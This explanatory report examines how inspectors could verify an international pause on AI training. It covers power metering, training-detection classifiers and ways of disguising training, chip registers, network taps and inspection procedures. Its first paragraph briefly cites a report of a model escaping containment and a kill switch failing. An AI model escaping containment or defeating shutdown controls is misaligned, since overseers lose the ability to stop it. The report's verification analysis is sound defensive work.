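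Software can also stop the chips' work without cutting their power. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it could stop the output of models in its research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This is useful in an emergency, but it gives a rival state only weak evidence of a shutdown, because the chips still have power and the company controls the software that would restart them. Software controls can also fail, as a kill switch at OpenAI did according to a September report, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

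### Holding a site below an agreed power level

States might not want to shut a site down completely, since existing AI services need some of its chips. They could instead agree to cap the site's power. The table shows what the H100 site could still do under several caps, assuming 16-bit training at 40% utilisation. Training in 8-bit would halve the times shown.

| Permitted power | H100s at full power | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
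|---|---|---|---|
| 140 MW (no limit) | 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 70 MW | 50,000 | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 14 MW | 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1 MW | 700 | 6 weeks | 11 years |

A 90% cut would delay a training run the size of a recent leading model by most of a year, which could be valuable during a pause of a few months. It would do little to enforce a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Like any energy cap, it also would not stop the operator from using all 14 megawatts for training.

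Computing would also fall by less than power if operators ran every chip more slowly, because chips usually perform more operations per joule at lower speeds. Nvidia and its partners are already testing, at a multi-megawatt scale, a system that adjusts a site's power when the utility asks. According to *field notes the data centre learns to flinch*, the system is designed to protect the performance of AI work during these adjustments. The pilot suggests that operators could comply with a power limit fairly easily and would have good tools for maintaining their output under it.

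The limit would be easier to check and harder to reverse if the operators disconnected whole halls. Suppose the site has ten halls of 14 megawatts each. If nine were disconnected, their meters should read zero, and inspectors could concentrate on the work in the tenth. If all ten ran at a tenth of their normal power instead, the site would draw the same total power, but inspectors would have ten halls to examine and the operators could return to full power within seconds.

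### What a meter could have confirmed about OpenAI's pause

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, having already paused some training in August. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The pause was voluntary and not part of an agreement with any state, but it shows what a real pause can look like from outside.

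According to Beijing Business Today (北京商报), OpenAI stopped training, evaluation, and inference in which the newest models used tools, but only for internal development. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers continued as normal, so this was not a shutdown. Evaluation is itself a form of inference, because testers give a model tasks and examine the answers. OpenAI had therefore stopped some inference and continued the rest, depending on which model was running and for what purpose, neither of which a power meter measures.

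Suppose an inspector had been watching a one-gigawatt site that drew 700 megawatts before the pause, 280 of them for the work that OpenAI was about to stop. The reading during the pause would have depended on what the company did with the chips:

- If it had disconnected them, the site would have drawn 420 megawatts.
- If it had left them idle, at 23% of their previous power, the site would have drawn about 484 megawatts.
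- If it had given them other work, the reading could have stayed at 700 megawatts.

OpenAI had good reasons to use the chips for other work. Days before the pause, it was so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath 2026) reports that the company shifted resources towards safety during the August pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, included plans for more alignment research and more monitoring of models' written reasoning, both of which need chips.

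A reading of 700 megawatts throughout the pause would therefore have been no evidence of whether OpenAI had kept its word. A fall to 420 megawatts on September 20 would have shown that a large amount of work stopped that day, five days before the company announced the pause. But the inspector could not have told from the total whether OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models, training smaller ones, or doing something unrelated. OpenAI could also have moved the training to another site.

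To make such a pause verifiable with meters, the company would have to concentrate the affected work in particular halls, show inspectors that it was there, and then disconnect those halls. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 H100s unused for 11 days would cost about $53 million. A company with customers waiting would be unlikely to do this voluntarily, though an agreement between states could require it. Even then, the meters would prove only that the disconnected chips did nothing, and the chips still serving ChatGPT could have taken over the training.

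## Can meters show that a working site is not training?

States might prefer a looser pause that lets companies run existing models but not train new ones. Meters at the declared sites would then show hundreds of megawatts whether or not the operators complied. The inspectorate would have to work out from the power record whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones.

### Why training and inference can look different

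A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In inference, the chips run the text through the model in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's parameters should change, and an update, which changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) therefore estimates that training uses three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. But a meter can't count tokens, so an inspector could use this ratio only if the operator truthfully reported how much text the site had processed.

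The power draw of a large training run also rises and falls repeatedly. Thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then pause to exchange results before the next round. Their power is high while they calculate and drops while they wait. According to *EasyRider*, a large cluster can shed 80–95% of its load in a fraction of a second, and does so every few seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives an illustrative calculation in which the swing for 100,000 GPUs is 67 megawatts, about half of what a site with that many H100s draws. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) measured eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter model and found that power dropped at regular intervals in all of them.

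Power draw is usually less regular during inference than during training. A chip first reads the user's prompt, which keeps its arithmetic units busy, and then generates the answer one token at a time, often waiting for memory. Requests start and finish at different moments, so the rises and falls in power across many chips tend not to coincide. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of GPU power readings from fine-tuning and inference, includes a score for irregularity that is low when the variation in power is concentrated at a few frequencies, as in a steady cycle, and high when it is spread over many.

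An inspector could check either how much power a site draws or the pattern in which that power rises and falls. A billing meter that stores quarter-hour totals records only the amount. A site may also smooth out the pattern for innocent reasons, because sudden swings in power are a problem for the grid. *EasyRider* describes equipment that does this. Inspectors at such a site would need a meter between the equipment and the chips.

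### When the operator has a reason to hide

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that cloud companies could probably recognise large training runs from technical data they already hold about their customers' work. Most customers have no reason to disguise what they are doing, but the paper listed making this method robust against those who do as an unsolved problem.

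If inspectors treat high utilisation as a sign of training, a state could slow its training to match the utilisation of inference. For example, if training normally runs at 40% utilisation and inference at 20%, the state could run its training at 20%. On 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP would then take 58 days instead of 29. A state that badly wanted the model might accept that delay, although it is far more than the 20% slowdown that Scher and Thiergart had in mind. They also doubt that power draw tracks utilisation closely, especially when the operator is trying to mislead.

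This argument holds for a meter that records only average power. It is weaker for one that takes frequent readings, because training at half speed could draw the same average power as inference while its power draw still rose and fell in a regular cycle.

Averages also do little to detect training that runs alongside permitted work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues measured how much extra computation an operator could add without raising total energy use above what permitted work alone might use. On Nvidia's A100, an older chip, the amount was at least 41% of the chip's capacity.

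### What classifiers have achieved

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Once a second, they took nine readings from each chip's built-in sensors, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

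Over five rounds, they then invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier on each new batch. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it recognised that disguise every time. Its accuracy averaged 92% on disguises it had not been trained on. It did worst on those designed with knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked, catching them 43–87% of the time.

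The built-in readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their result conditional on chips that protect the readings from tampering. According to Kimpson and colleagues, such protection doesn't exist yet.

The coil that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped around a chip's power cables avoids this problem, because it would belong to the inspectorate. They tried four ways of disguising training on 17 language models, training their classifier on three disguises at a time and testing it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises but only 48–88% under the other. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when a chip updates the model, which raised detection under that disguise to at least 98%. But they wrote the rule after seeing which disguise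 worked, and a state would not give inspectors that chance. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, so a run took about three times as long under the slowest one.

Both experiments put the sensor on or beside the chip. The main evidence on metering a whole site's supply is a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method searches the site's power for the training cycle, which repeats about once a second. In a real run the cycle changes speed as chips overheat or the network becomes congested, so they adapted a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as its frequency drifts. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the method detected undisguised training in 96–100% of five-minute recordings. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the cycle was steady but only 23% under moderate drift.

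The team also simulated eight disguises at 46 settings, and in 43 of those settings the method still detected at least 95% of the recordings. The most effective disguise they found hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the method caught 87% of the runs that used it. Watching for longer would not have caught nearly all of the rest.

| Experiment | Sensor | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
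|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built into the chip, once a second | 98.2% accuracy across all runs, including disguised ones | 92% on average for unfamiliar disguises; 43–87% for the hardest |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Coil on one chip's power cables | 97% accuracy | At least 99% for three unfamiliar disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with the added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole site | 96–100% of five-minute recordings | 27% of recordings under the best disguise; 87% of runs within a day |

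Kimpson and colleagues conclude that hiding training adds a large computational burden, because the best disguise required 93% more computation to train an equally good model. That is close to the doubling in the utilisation example, so a state prepared to accept one would probably accept the other. The estimate also comes from a model of only 30 million parameters, and the figure could be different for a large one.

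The training half of the simulation's data is based on published measurements, but the team built the inference half themselves and have not checked it against a real site. They also did not test training that made up less than a fifth of the load. At a gigawatt site, a run at the MIRI draft's ceiling could be a much smaller share than that.

### Recording a baseline

Scher and Thiergart's remedy is to give inspectors reliable examples from the site itself. It would work like this:

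1. The operator says what work it wants to run, such as answering requests with a particular model, and lets inspectors read the code.
2. The chips run that work while the inspectors record power draw and perhaps network activity. The recordings form the baseline signature.
3. The inspectors give up their access to the code, but the sensors stay in place.
4. Software compares new readings with the baseline.
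5. If the readings depart too far from it, or the operator makes a major change to the work, the inspectors review the code again.

This makes cheating harder because hidden training has to resemble the specific work the operator declared, whereas to fool an ordinary classifier it only has to look unlike training. Inspectors also don't need to guess in advance how a state might cheat.

Kimpson found no earlier test of the idea against an operator trying to hide training. In the single-chip experiment described earlier, a monitor with a complete baseline flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings of training, including training under five kinds of disguise, although it had been given no examples of training. The result is promising, but the least conspicuous hidden training scored only just above the alarm threshold. Kimpson also didn't test the monitor against the type of disguise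 that had most weakened the two earlier classifiers, or adapt any disguise to the monitor.

Access to the code is a large concession. Scher and Thiergart suggest that neutral inspectors could live at the site and have limited contact with their home countries. They add that inspectors may find it hard to confirm that the code they see is the code running. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues propose recording the signatures on the inspectorate's own hardware instead. An operator could not tamper with that recording, but the method works only if the inspectorate's chips and the operator's chips draw power in much the same way.

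### When the permitted work changes

A pause would help keep baselines valid, because companies could not replace their models with newly trained ones. But they could still switch between existing models and improve the software that runs them, and demand would still vary from hour to hour.

Kimpson's results suggest that even small omissions from the baseline matter. When the baseline left out the reading of prompts, an ordinary part of answering a request, the monitor flagged every recording of it. A company that added image generation to a text service, for example, would probably need a new baseline recording and therefore another code review.

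The same work can also look different on different days. A baseline recorded over about four minutes flagged 29% of identical work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same session. Kimpson's full baseline, recorded over several days, flagged only 0.6% of the text generation on the test day. But Kimpson did not test how many recordings a company would need if it served dozens of models to millions of users.

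Inspectors could make the monitor more tolerant, which would reduce false alarms but make it easier to hide work. They could also record every variation, but this would require more frequent access to the code.

An alarm from such a monitor means the work is undeclared, but it may not be training. Ordinary computing unrelated to AI kept Kimpson's monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. The monitor also flagged a program that ran the computations of training but discarded every change to the model. Kimpson therefore compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

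Investigations cost money and expose secrets. If an alarm forced the operator to stop a hall of 10,000 H100s for a day, the lost computing would be worth about $480,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The inspected state might also have to show inspectors its code again, perhaps because of an unannounced software update.

False alarms increase with the number of sensors. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At the same rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 an hour. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that was not training. At that rate, it would flag roughly 3,000 chips by mistake at any moment on a site of the same size. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many chips raise alarms together, because a large training run needs thousands of chips. But a software update could also trigger alarms on thousands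 of chips at once.

A single meter for the whole site is easier to manage. With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording, it would raise about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduce that number by combining the evidence from successive recordings, and their method raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest work. If inspectors started a new test each day at all 96 sites in Epoch AI's data, they could expect about one false alarm a week.

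Real sites might produce more false alarms, because some permitted work also has a regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues give the examples of testing a model on large batches of questions and running servers that only read prompts. An agreement might also permit some fine-tuning, which the method would detect as training. If compliant sites often set off alarms for these reasons, a state that was cheating could offer the same explanation.

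### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

The experiments above focused on conventional training, in which a model learns from a fixed set of data. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, especially to teach models to reason. The model generates many attempts at a task, software scores them, and an update makes the better attempts more likely. The updated model then has to generate new attempts, because the old ones came from the model before the update.

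Much of the computation therefore goes into generating text. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), this took at least half of the training time for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *SortedRL* (2026) reports a share as high as 70% of computing resources when the model writes long answers, and predicts that it will grow as models learn longer tasks. The share varies with model size, the task, the length of the attempts and how they are scored (*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, 2026), so an inspector has no fixed ratio to look for.

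Reinforcement learning can also reverse the usual difference in power. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives measurements from the training of Olmo 3, a family of language models. The GPUs that generated text drew about 600 watts each, close to their maximum, while those that updated the model drew only 130–220 watts because they were waiting for new text to arrive. An inspector who took high power as a sign of training would have suspected the GPUs generating text instead of those updating the model.

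*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that turning the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 into a reasoning model took 17 times as much data center energy as turning it into one that simply follows instructions, mostly because of the text the model had to generate. The paper also tests software that saves electricity by setting different chip speeds for generating text and updating the model. An operator who adopted it would change the site's power pattern for a legitimate reason.

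The rhythm also differs. *SortedRL* reports that one round of generation for a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15–20 minutes, whereas Kimpson and colleagues' method searches for cycles of roughly half a second to three seconds. The method might still find such a cycle while the chips update the model, but those chips could be a small part of the site's load.

A baseline signature would not solve the problem, because the generation step is inference. If an approved model writes a million answers to mathematics problems, the chips do the same work whether the answers are sent to customers or used in the next update. The readings would match the baseline, so the monitor would be right not to raise an alarm. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that how the growth of inference affects AI governance depends crucially on which of these two purposes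 it serves.

Some alternatives to power measurement have the same weakness. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the bandwidth between chips, and *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a working prototype of such limits. But *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that reinforcement learning needs little communication between servers, so these limits might not slow it much.

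Negotiators could write the rule so that generating text for training counts as training. The MIRI draft covers any computation that optimises a model's parameters, but it is unclear whether this includes generating the training text beforehand. Negotiators could instead limit the share of a site's computation that goes to training, but *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that checking such totals will not be sufficient. To enforce either rule, inspectors would have to find out where the generated text goes, which would require network taps or access to the operator's records.

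## How would meter readings be combined with chip counts and inspections?

Inspectors need a reliable list of a site's chips to interpret its power readings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would provide this list through chip accounting, which means keeping and checking a register of AI chips. Inspectors can use the register to calculate how much power a declared site should need. A reading well above that amount is a reason to check the register again.

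### Tracking chips from the factory

Under the MIRI draft, states would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and announce chip transfers 14 days ahead. The coalition's technical body would have to approve each transfer, and inspectors could watch it. Broken chips would stay on the register as working chips until the technical body certified their destruction. Otherwise an operator could report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

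Under Article VI, the technical body would also track each new chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to its installation at a declared site. If it could not track a factory's output, production there would stop. Such tracking is feasible because few companies can do the work. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. China's growing domestic industry is a partial exception.

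With factory records, inspectors can draw up a balance for the whole world:

chips produced = chips on the register + chips in transit + chips certified as destroyed + small stocks below the reporting threshold + missing chips

For chips made after the agreement, inspectors would have their own count from the factory. For older chips, they would depend mostly on sales records. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that millions of AI chips already existed and that they knew of no central tracking. The MIRI draft estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A million H100s would have nearly the computing capacity of Colossus 2, one of the world's largest data centers, so even a careful count could be wrong by that much.

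### Comparing the register with the meters

Scher and Thiergart use the term "power accounting" for comparing metered power with the power that declared chips would need. Suppose the register lists 500,000 H100s at a site. Each H100 draws at most about 1.4 kilowatts from the site's supply, including its share of the server and cooling, so the declared chips can account for up to 700 megawatts. If the meters show 760 megawatts, the unexplained 60 megawatts could power about 43,000 more H100s. Running 16-bit operations at 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in 16 hours and 10^26 in a little over two months.

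A 0.5% error in the meters would account for less than 4 of the 60 megawatts. The 1.4-kilowatt figure is a bigger source of doubt. It is based on a PUE of 1.09, and a PUE of 1.19 would account for the whole gap. It also leaves out network equipment and storage. Epoch AI estimates that such equipment adds 14% to server power at sites with GB200 servers, which would be about 90 megawatts here. The MIRI draft's register covers AI chips and their connections, so an inspectorate that wanted to use power accounting would also have to ask for a list of the other equipment.

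| Innocent explanation | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|
| A faulty meter | The duplicate meter and the site's energy balance |
| Extra cooling in hot weather | The cooling feeders and the outdoor temperature |
| A battery that is recharging | The battery's two-way meter |
| New chips since the last update of the register | The technical body's approvals of transfers |
| Network, storage and ordinary servers | A list of this equipment, with trial measurements on a few racks |
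| Engineers testing a new hall with electric heaters | The hall itself |
| The wrong type of chip in the register | The labels on a few servers |

The order matters because inspectors can settle the first four explanations from records they already have, perhaps within an hour. Checking the others requires entering the halls, and readings from the hall feeders would show which halls to enter.

The 700-megawatt ceiling also leaves room for undeclared equipment, because it assumes that servers draw their full rated power. At 76% of rated power, the figure Parshall cites for the heaviest jobs, the 500,000 chips would draw about 530 megawatts, and undeclared equipment could draw another 170 megawatts before the total passed the ceiling.

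### Why a low reading proves less

Suppose the meters show 500 megawatts, and the operators say that all 500,000 chips are in place and moderately busy. The reading fits that account, but it also fits two others. The site could hold only 357,000 chips, all running at full power, with the other 143,000 at a secret site. Or the declared chips could be using 420 megawatts while 57,000 undeclared chips use the remaining 80.

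Inspectors could ask the operators to run every declared chip at full power for ten minutes. If many chips were missing, the metered load would rise less than expected. But the operators could switch off any undeclared chips beforehand, so the test would not reveal them. They could also make up for missing chips with electric heaters, since a heater and a server that draw the same steady power produce the same meter reading.

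Power accounting is weakest when an operator replaces declared chips with more efficient ones. The 700 megawatts that supply 500,000 H100s could supply GB200s equivalent to about 970,000 H100s. The meters would show no change while the site's computing capacity almost doubled. Inspectors would have to look at the chips to notice the replacement.

### How many chips to check

At one minute per chip, counting all 500,000 chips would take almost a year of continuous work. Inspectors can instead pick entries from the register at random and ask to see those chips. If 1% of the entries are false, the chance that 300 checks all miss them is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Those checks would take five hours and have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry.

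The number of checks depends on the share of false entries and barely on the size of the site. The table assumes that each false entry represents an H100 that the state is using elsewhere at 40% utilisation.

| False entries | Chips missing from the site | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time for the missing chips to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50,000 | 29 | 14 hours |
| 1% | 5,000 | 300 | 6 days |
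| 0.1% | 500 | 3,000 | 2 months |
| 0.01% | 50 | about 30,000 | 19 months |

Sampling chips works well for detecting the large diversions that matter most under a cap of 10^26 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24, even 500 missing chips would matter, and inspectors would need about fifty hours per visit to have a good chance of noticing they were gone.

The 97% chance of finding a false entry assumes that inspectors choose each chip independently at random. They could save time by checking all 360 chips in five racks of 72, but if the false entries filled whole racks, those checks would provide only as much information as five independent ones, and the chance would fall to 5%.

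Checks that start from the register can reveal only missing chips. To find unregistered ones, inspectors have to choose random positions in the halls and check whether the chips there are in the register. This works only in rooms they know about. Inspectors also need to stop the operator from showing them the same chips at two sites, which is a reason for the cameras and exit controls that Scher and Thiergart recommend.

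Serial numbers do not prove identity either, because Scher and Thiergart warn that a capable state could defeat ordinary ones. A secret key stored in each chip would be harder to copy, but Scher and Thiergart are unsure how well existing chips protect such keys. Even honest registers contain mistakes. If clerks had mistyped one entry in a thousand, 300 checks would find at least one error about a quarter of the time.

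### Accounting for the chips' time

An accurate register shows what a site could compute, and Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting to establish what it actually computed. The operator declares how the chips were used, inspectors verify as much of the declaration as they can, and the operator then has to show that the unverified time is too short for a violation.

A site with 500,000 H100s has 4.4 billion chip-hours a year. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which is 1.6% of the year's total. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 98.4% of the chips' time. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 0.016%, so they would have to account for more than 99.98%.

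A meter on each rack could help check whether chips are idle when the operator says they are. If 25,000 chips are supposed to be idle, their servers should draw about 7 megawatts, assuming, as earlier, that idle equipment draws 23% of full power. At full power they would draw 32 megawatts. The 25-megawatt difference would be easy to see on the meters for those racks, but it could be hard to distinguish from normal variation in the site's total.

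Declared operations may also differ from the operations the chips performed. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. This technique is common and legitimate, but an operator could falsely claim to have used it and do forbidden work in the extra time.

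### Re-running declared work

To check a declaration, inspectors can repeat part of the work. For a training run, the operator would hand over the code, the data, and copies of the model saved at different stages. The inspectors would rerun a short, randomly chosen segment on other computers and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. To prevent an operator from declaring one long run as several short ones, each run would have to start from random values that the inspectors could reproduce. Both states would have to trust the computers used for this check not to leak the model, and such computers do not yet exist.

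If the results match, the declared work really happened, but the operator might have done other work too. Kimpson and colleagues derive a limit on how much work an operator could hide within the energy total:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

In a hypothetical case, an operator declares 100 jobs that could each plausibly use between 8 and 12 kilowatt-hours, so the inspectorate has to accept any total up to 1,200 kilowatt-hours. If the operator runs them efficiently at 8 each, it has 400 kilowatt-hours left, enough for 80 hidden jobs that use 5 each. If the inspectorate re-runs some of the declared jobs and finds that they need between 8 and 8.4, the operator has only 40 kilowatt-hours left, enough for 8 hidden jobs.

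Kimpson and colleagues found that, on Nvidia's A100 chips, a perfect power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is counted in the declared number format, and hidden work could use a faster one. When the inspectorate could also re-run the declared work at a known chip speed and voltage, the figure fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions the researchers considered.

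This is the best evidence so far that a meter combined with re-running is much more useful than a meter alone. Even so, 5.9% of a large site is a lot of computing. If the figure held for the 500,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach 10^24 FLOP in under ten hours and 10^26 FLOP in about 40 days. Re-running also cannot narrow the last term in the formula, because the inspectorate does not know what the hidden work is or how little energy it needs.

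### Network taps

Operators could choose which work to declare, so inspectors also need evidence the operators did not choose. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, on the link between the data center and the outside world. A device there would hash and timestamp everything that passed. The operator would later have to show that the declared work matched the recorded traffic.

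*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes placing the taps inside the data center, where they would record enough to identify every pass of data through a model and the hardware that ran it. Inspectors could detect the reinforcement learning that does not show up in power readings by re-running random samples of the recorded work and tracing where generated text went.

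A network tap records traffic only on the cables it is attached to. A group of chips could train a model for weeks on data already inside the building and send nothing over the outside link until the model was finished, but it would draw electricity the whole time. Ten thousand H100s at full power would add about 14 megawatts to the site's load, with no recorded traffic to account for the increase. Inspectors could not tell from the meter what the chips were doing, but the mismatch would give them a reason to look for unmonitored cables.

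### Limits on the connections between chips

Bandwidth limits work because groups of chips exchange far more data in training than in inference. In standard training, each group works on different data and then shares its gradients, the corrections it calculates for the model. Gradients are far larger than the questions and answers in inference.

Scher and Thiergart work through an example based on Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, and groups of 128 H100s:

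1. One set of gradients takes about 810 gigabytes, and a training step takes 6.2 seconds, so each group has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second.
2. During inference, a group needs at most about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less.
3. Newer training methods exchange gradients less often and compress them. Together these might reduce the requirement 10,000-fold, to 13 megabytes a second.
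4. A limit of 125 kilobytes a second would leave room for inference and still make even this more economical training about 100 times slower.

Under that limit, loading the model into a group's memory would take 75 days. Operators would therefore need a faster connection periodically, perhaps every 48 hours, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody used it for anything else. Scher and Thiergart present the numbers as an illustration. They also note that training can be divided so that each group handles a few layers of the model, which narrows the gap between training and inference from over a million to perhaps a thousand.

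Inspectors would check the limits mainly by examining the network equipment and watching it with cameras. Meters on each group could provide a further check. If groups are answering separate requests, their power use should not rise and fall together from second to second. If the power use of dozens of groups did, they might be exchanging data over a hidden link. This sign could be weaker with the newer training methods, because the groups in Scher and Thiergart's example exchange gradients only about every ten minutes.

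### Which instrument would notice what

The table assumes that the site has sub-meters on its halls and that the taps cover the declared chips.

| Violation | Meters | Register and chip checks | Taps and re-running | Visits and intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting a hall that should be off | Yes, within minutes | No | Only if its cables are tapped | Yes, if the visit comes in time |
| Undeclared chips in a metered hall | Only if the load exceeds what declared equipment could draw | Yes, if inspectors check random positions | Only if their cables are tapped | Yes |
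| A secret room with its own power supply | No | No | No | Yes, from cables, heat or a whistleblower |
| Removing declared chips | Sometimes, from a lasting fall in load | Yes | Sometimes, if declared work becomes impossible | Yes, from cameras and exit controls |
| Replacing chips with more efficient ones | No | Yes | Sometimes, if work finishes too fast | Yes |
| Forbidden training on declared chips | Sometimes, from the power pattern | No | Yes, if the records are nearly complete | Sometimes, from staff |
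| Generating text for forbidden reinforcement learning | No | No | Yes, if inspectors can trace the text | Sometimes, from staff |
| One run divided among several declared sites | Rarely, since each site looks normal | No | Yes, from traffic between the sites | Sometimes |
| Training at an undeclared site | No | Only if chips are missing from factory or sales records | No | Sometimes |

Meters are the best instrument for detecting only one of these violations, the restart of a hall that should be off. For the others, they are most useful as a cheap, continuous check that helps inspectors decide when to use the slower and more intrusive methods.

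### Chips that nobody declared

Even if every declared site passes every check, a state could be training at an undeclared one with chips that it hid before the agreement began. Scher and Thiergart argue that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for sites, mainly because a state can divide a training run among many small sites. A run that needs 100,000 H100s, which draw about 130 megawatts, could use 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, about what 5,500 American homes use, or closer to 4 megawatts with GB200s. In 2024, about 500 data centers worldwide had a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, and any of them could have hosted such a cluster. Dividing the run might raise its cost by 30%, which a state determined to cheat could afford.

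Scher and Thiergart give two other reasons for tracking chips. First, most data centers had no AI chips, and more than 80% of data center electricity in 2024 went to other work, so inspecting every data center would take a lot of effort and needlessly expose sensitive government sites. Second, the chips came from fewer than 20 factories. Scher and Thiergart still recommend watching for new data centers, which looks sound given how many chips left the factories before anyone was tracking them.

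The MIRI draft is somewhat more optimistic about finding buildings. It describes clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents as easy to find, clusters of 10,000 as probably fairly easy, and clusters of 1,000 as uncertain. It expects clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Its appendix would require the largest clusters to be registered on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, with up to two years for the rest. A state could try to use that time to hide chips.

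In Plan A, its proposal for a verified slowdown, the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates that an agreement might keep the unmonitored share of the world's computing capacity as low as 0.1%. This is the optimistic end of the group's 80% confidence range.

Epoch AI's figures for December 2026 imply a world total of very roughly 33 million H100-equivalents, so if 0.1% were hidden, that would be 33,000. If one state held them all and could use them together, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 21 hours and 10^26 in about three months. If 1% were hidden, reaching 10^26 would take nine days. Hidden chips also limit how much stricter monitoring of declared sites can achieve. Once monitoring makes training at those sites a thousand times slower, using a hidden 0.1% is faster, and further effort would be more useful for finding the hidden chips.

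A state could also use declared chips to support a hidden training run. In reinforcement learning, generating text can take up to 70% of the computation. If the state generated the text at declared sites, where this would look like ordinary inference, 33,000 hidden chips could support a run that would normally need about 110,000. The state would have to keep sending updated versions of the model to the declared sites, and a strict bandwidth limit would make this very slow.

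### From a reading to an inspection

Suppose the metered load at the site with 500,000 H100s rises from 700 to 760 megawatts one night and stays there. Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, the inspectorate already has people or equipment at the site. The duplicate meters agree, the night is cool, and the battery is idle. Feeder readings show about 55 of the extra 60 megawatts going to one hall and the rest to its cooling. There is no record of chips being transferred to that hall.

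The inspectors ask to see the hall, but the operators refuse, saying that it contains new storage servers for a military customer. The draft allows less access at sensitive sites, so the refusal is not necessarily a violation. The other state sends a formal query under Article XI. The inspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the hall really contained 43,000 H100s, they could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP before the first deadline and seven such runs before the second. By the second deadline, they would have done less than a tenth of a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the procedure would still be fast enough if the cap were that high.

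On the fifth day, the inspected state gives inspectors a list of the storage servers and lets them examine a random sample of racks. If the racks match the list and their measured power adds up to about 55 megawatts, the inspectors close the matter and have a better figure for the site's expected load.

If the inspected state still refuses, the other state can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection based on a specific suspicion. Once the request is approved, the inspected state has 24 hours to open the site, during which officials can watch it and search vehicles as they leave. Forty-three thousand H100s would fill more than 5,000 servers, which would be hard to remove unseen. The state could easily switch them off, but inspectors would still find the unregistered servers, and the meter log would show when the load fell.

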